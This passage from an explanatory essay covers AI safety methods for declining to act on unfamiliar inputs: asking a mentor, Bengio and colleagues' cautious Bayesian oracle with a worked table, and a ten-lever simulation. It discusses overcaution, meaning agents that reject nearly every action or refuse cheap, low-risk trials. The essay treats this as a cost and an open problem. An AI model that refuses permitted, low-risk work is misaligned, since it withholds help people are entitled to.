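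If no mentor is available, the agent can take a safe action that gives zero reward. Plaut describes a joint result with Sarah Liaw in which an agent starts near familiar inputs and gradually explores further out, and its average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero. The proof assumes that rewards can't drop suddenly as inputs become less familiar, which could easily be false for a dial that jams one click beyond the data.

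### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees. But the highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the correct member's.

If such a committee included members with very implausible theories, it would veto almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. An action's risk is then the highest probability of harm under any theory they keep.

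Suppose three theories agree about settings 1 to 3 but disagree about whether setting 4 would break the machine.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that setting 4 breaks the machine | Share of the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 4 is safe | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |
| A gear is worn | 0.09 | 10% | 9.1% |
| The mechanism is blocked | 0.01 | 100% | 1% |

An ordinary Bayesian average gives a risk of 1.9%. With α = 5%, we drop the third theory and get a risk of 10%, but with α = 0.5%, we keep it and get 100%.

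The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability, P. If α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the calculated risk is never lower than the true one. This is because, by a result about Bayesian updating, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × P with probability at least 1 − δ. The total so far is at most 1, so in that case we never drop the true theory.

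To be 95% sure of keeping a true theory with a prior of 1%, we need α below 0.05%. With α that small, we would have to keep all three theories in the table and forbid setting 4, and more data from settings 1 to 3 wouldn't change this.

Each theory must also specify the chance of harm at setting 4. Bengio and colleagues note that we can't derive an action's effect from a theory's joint distribution if the theory gives that situation and action probability zero. The conditional probability is again 0/0. If the true theory has a prior of zero, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method could approve setting 4 because none of its theories includes a breakdown.

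They tested the method on a simulated ten-lever machine that exploded if a reward was too high. With α close to 0, the agent rejected nearly every action and rarely died, but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and often died. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as an agent that used the ordinary Bayesian average. How to limit excessive caution remains an open problem.

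### How much does declining assume?

All these methods require a choice about which inputs are unfamiliar or which theories are plausible, and the 300 trials don't determine that choice. A learner that considers only straight lines, or that measures distance in volts, may answer confidently at setting 4 when it should decline. Manski (1992) points out in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that a model's failure outside the support is "inherently not detectable" from data of the same kind, so the trials would not reveal the mistake.

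Recognising unfamiliar inputs is hard in practice too. Plaut and colleagues tried several ways to decide when the CoinRun agent should ask for help. Some sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtle change. One of the two best methods simply made the agent more likely to have asked for help the longer it played. This method works only because running to the wrong place is harmless in this game.

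Even so, declining requires much less than naming the outcome. The two Bayesian learners described earlier predicted 60% and 20% because one gave a jam at setting 4 a probability of 25% and the other 75%. If both use the rule for keeping theories with α = 5%, both keep the jam and the continued rise, so they report the same range of 0% to 80% despite their different probabilities. The choice between "yes" and "yo" doesn't matter here either, since it only changes which rule has a probability of 8/9 and which has 1/9, and both are above 5%. But a learner who gives a jam only 1% would drop it and report 80%.

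A learner that declines to predict can miss opportunities. If setting 4 would succeed 80% of the time, a customer who leaves the machine off gives up $2 per trial. When failures cost only $2, it makes more sense to try the setting, because 185 trials would cost at most $370 and give a fairly good estimate. Refusing is much easier to defend when one failure could destroy the machine.

A learner that refuses selectively can also remain almost as helpful. Plaut reports that, across 12 language models and 144 simulated tasks, instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test whether a general reminder to be safe would have worked as well.

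However, a learner can't decline to predict at every new input, because even a trial at setting 2 tomorrow is new if the date counts as an input. To be of any use, the learner must assume that the date doesn't matter.
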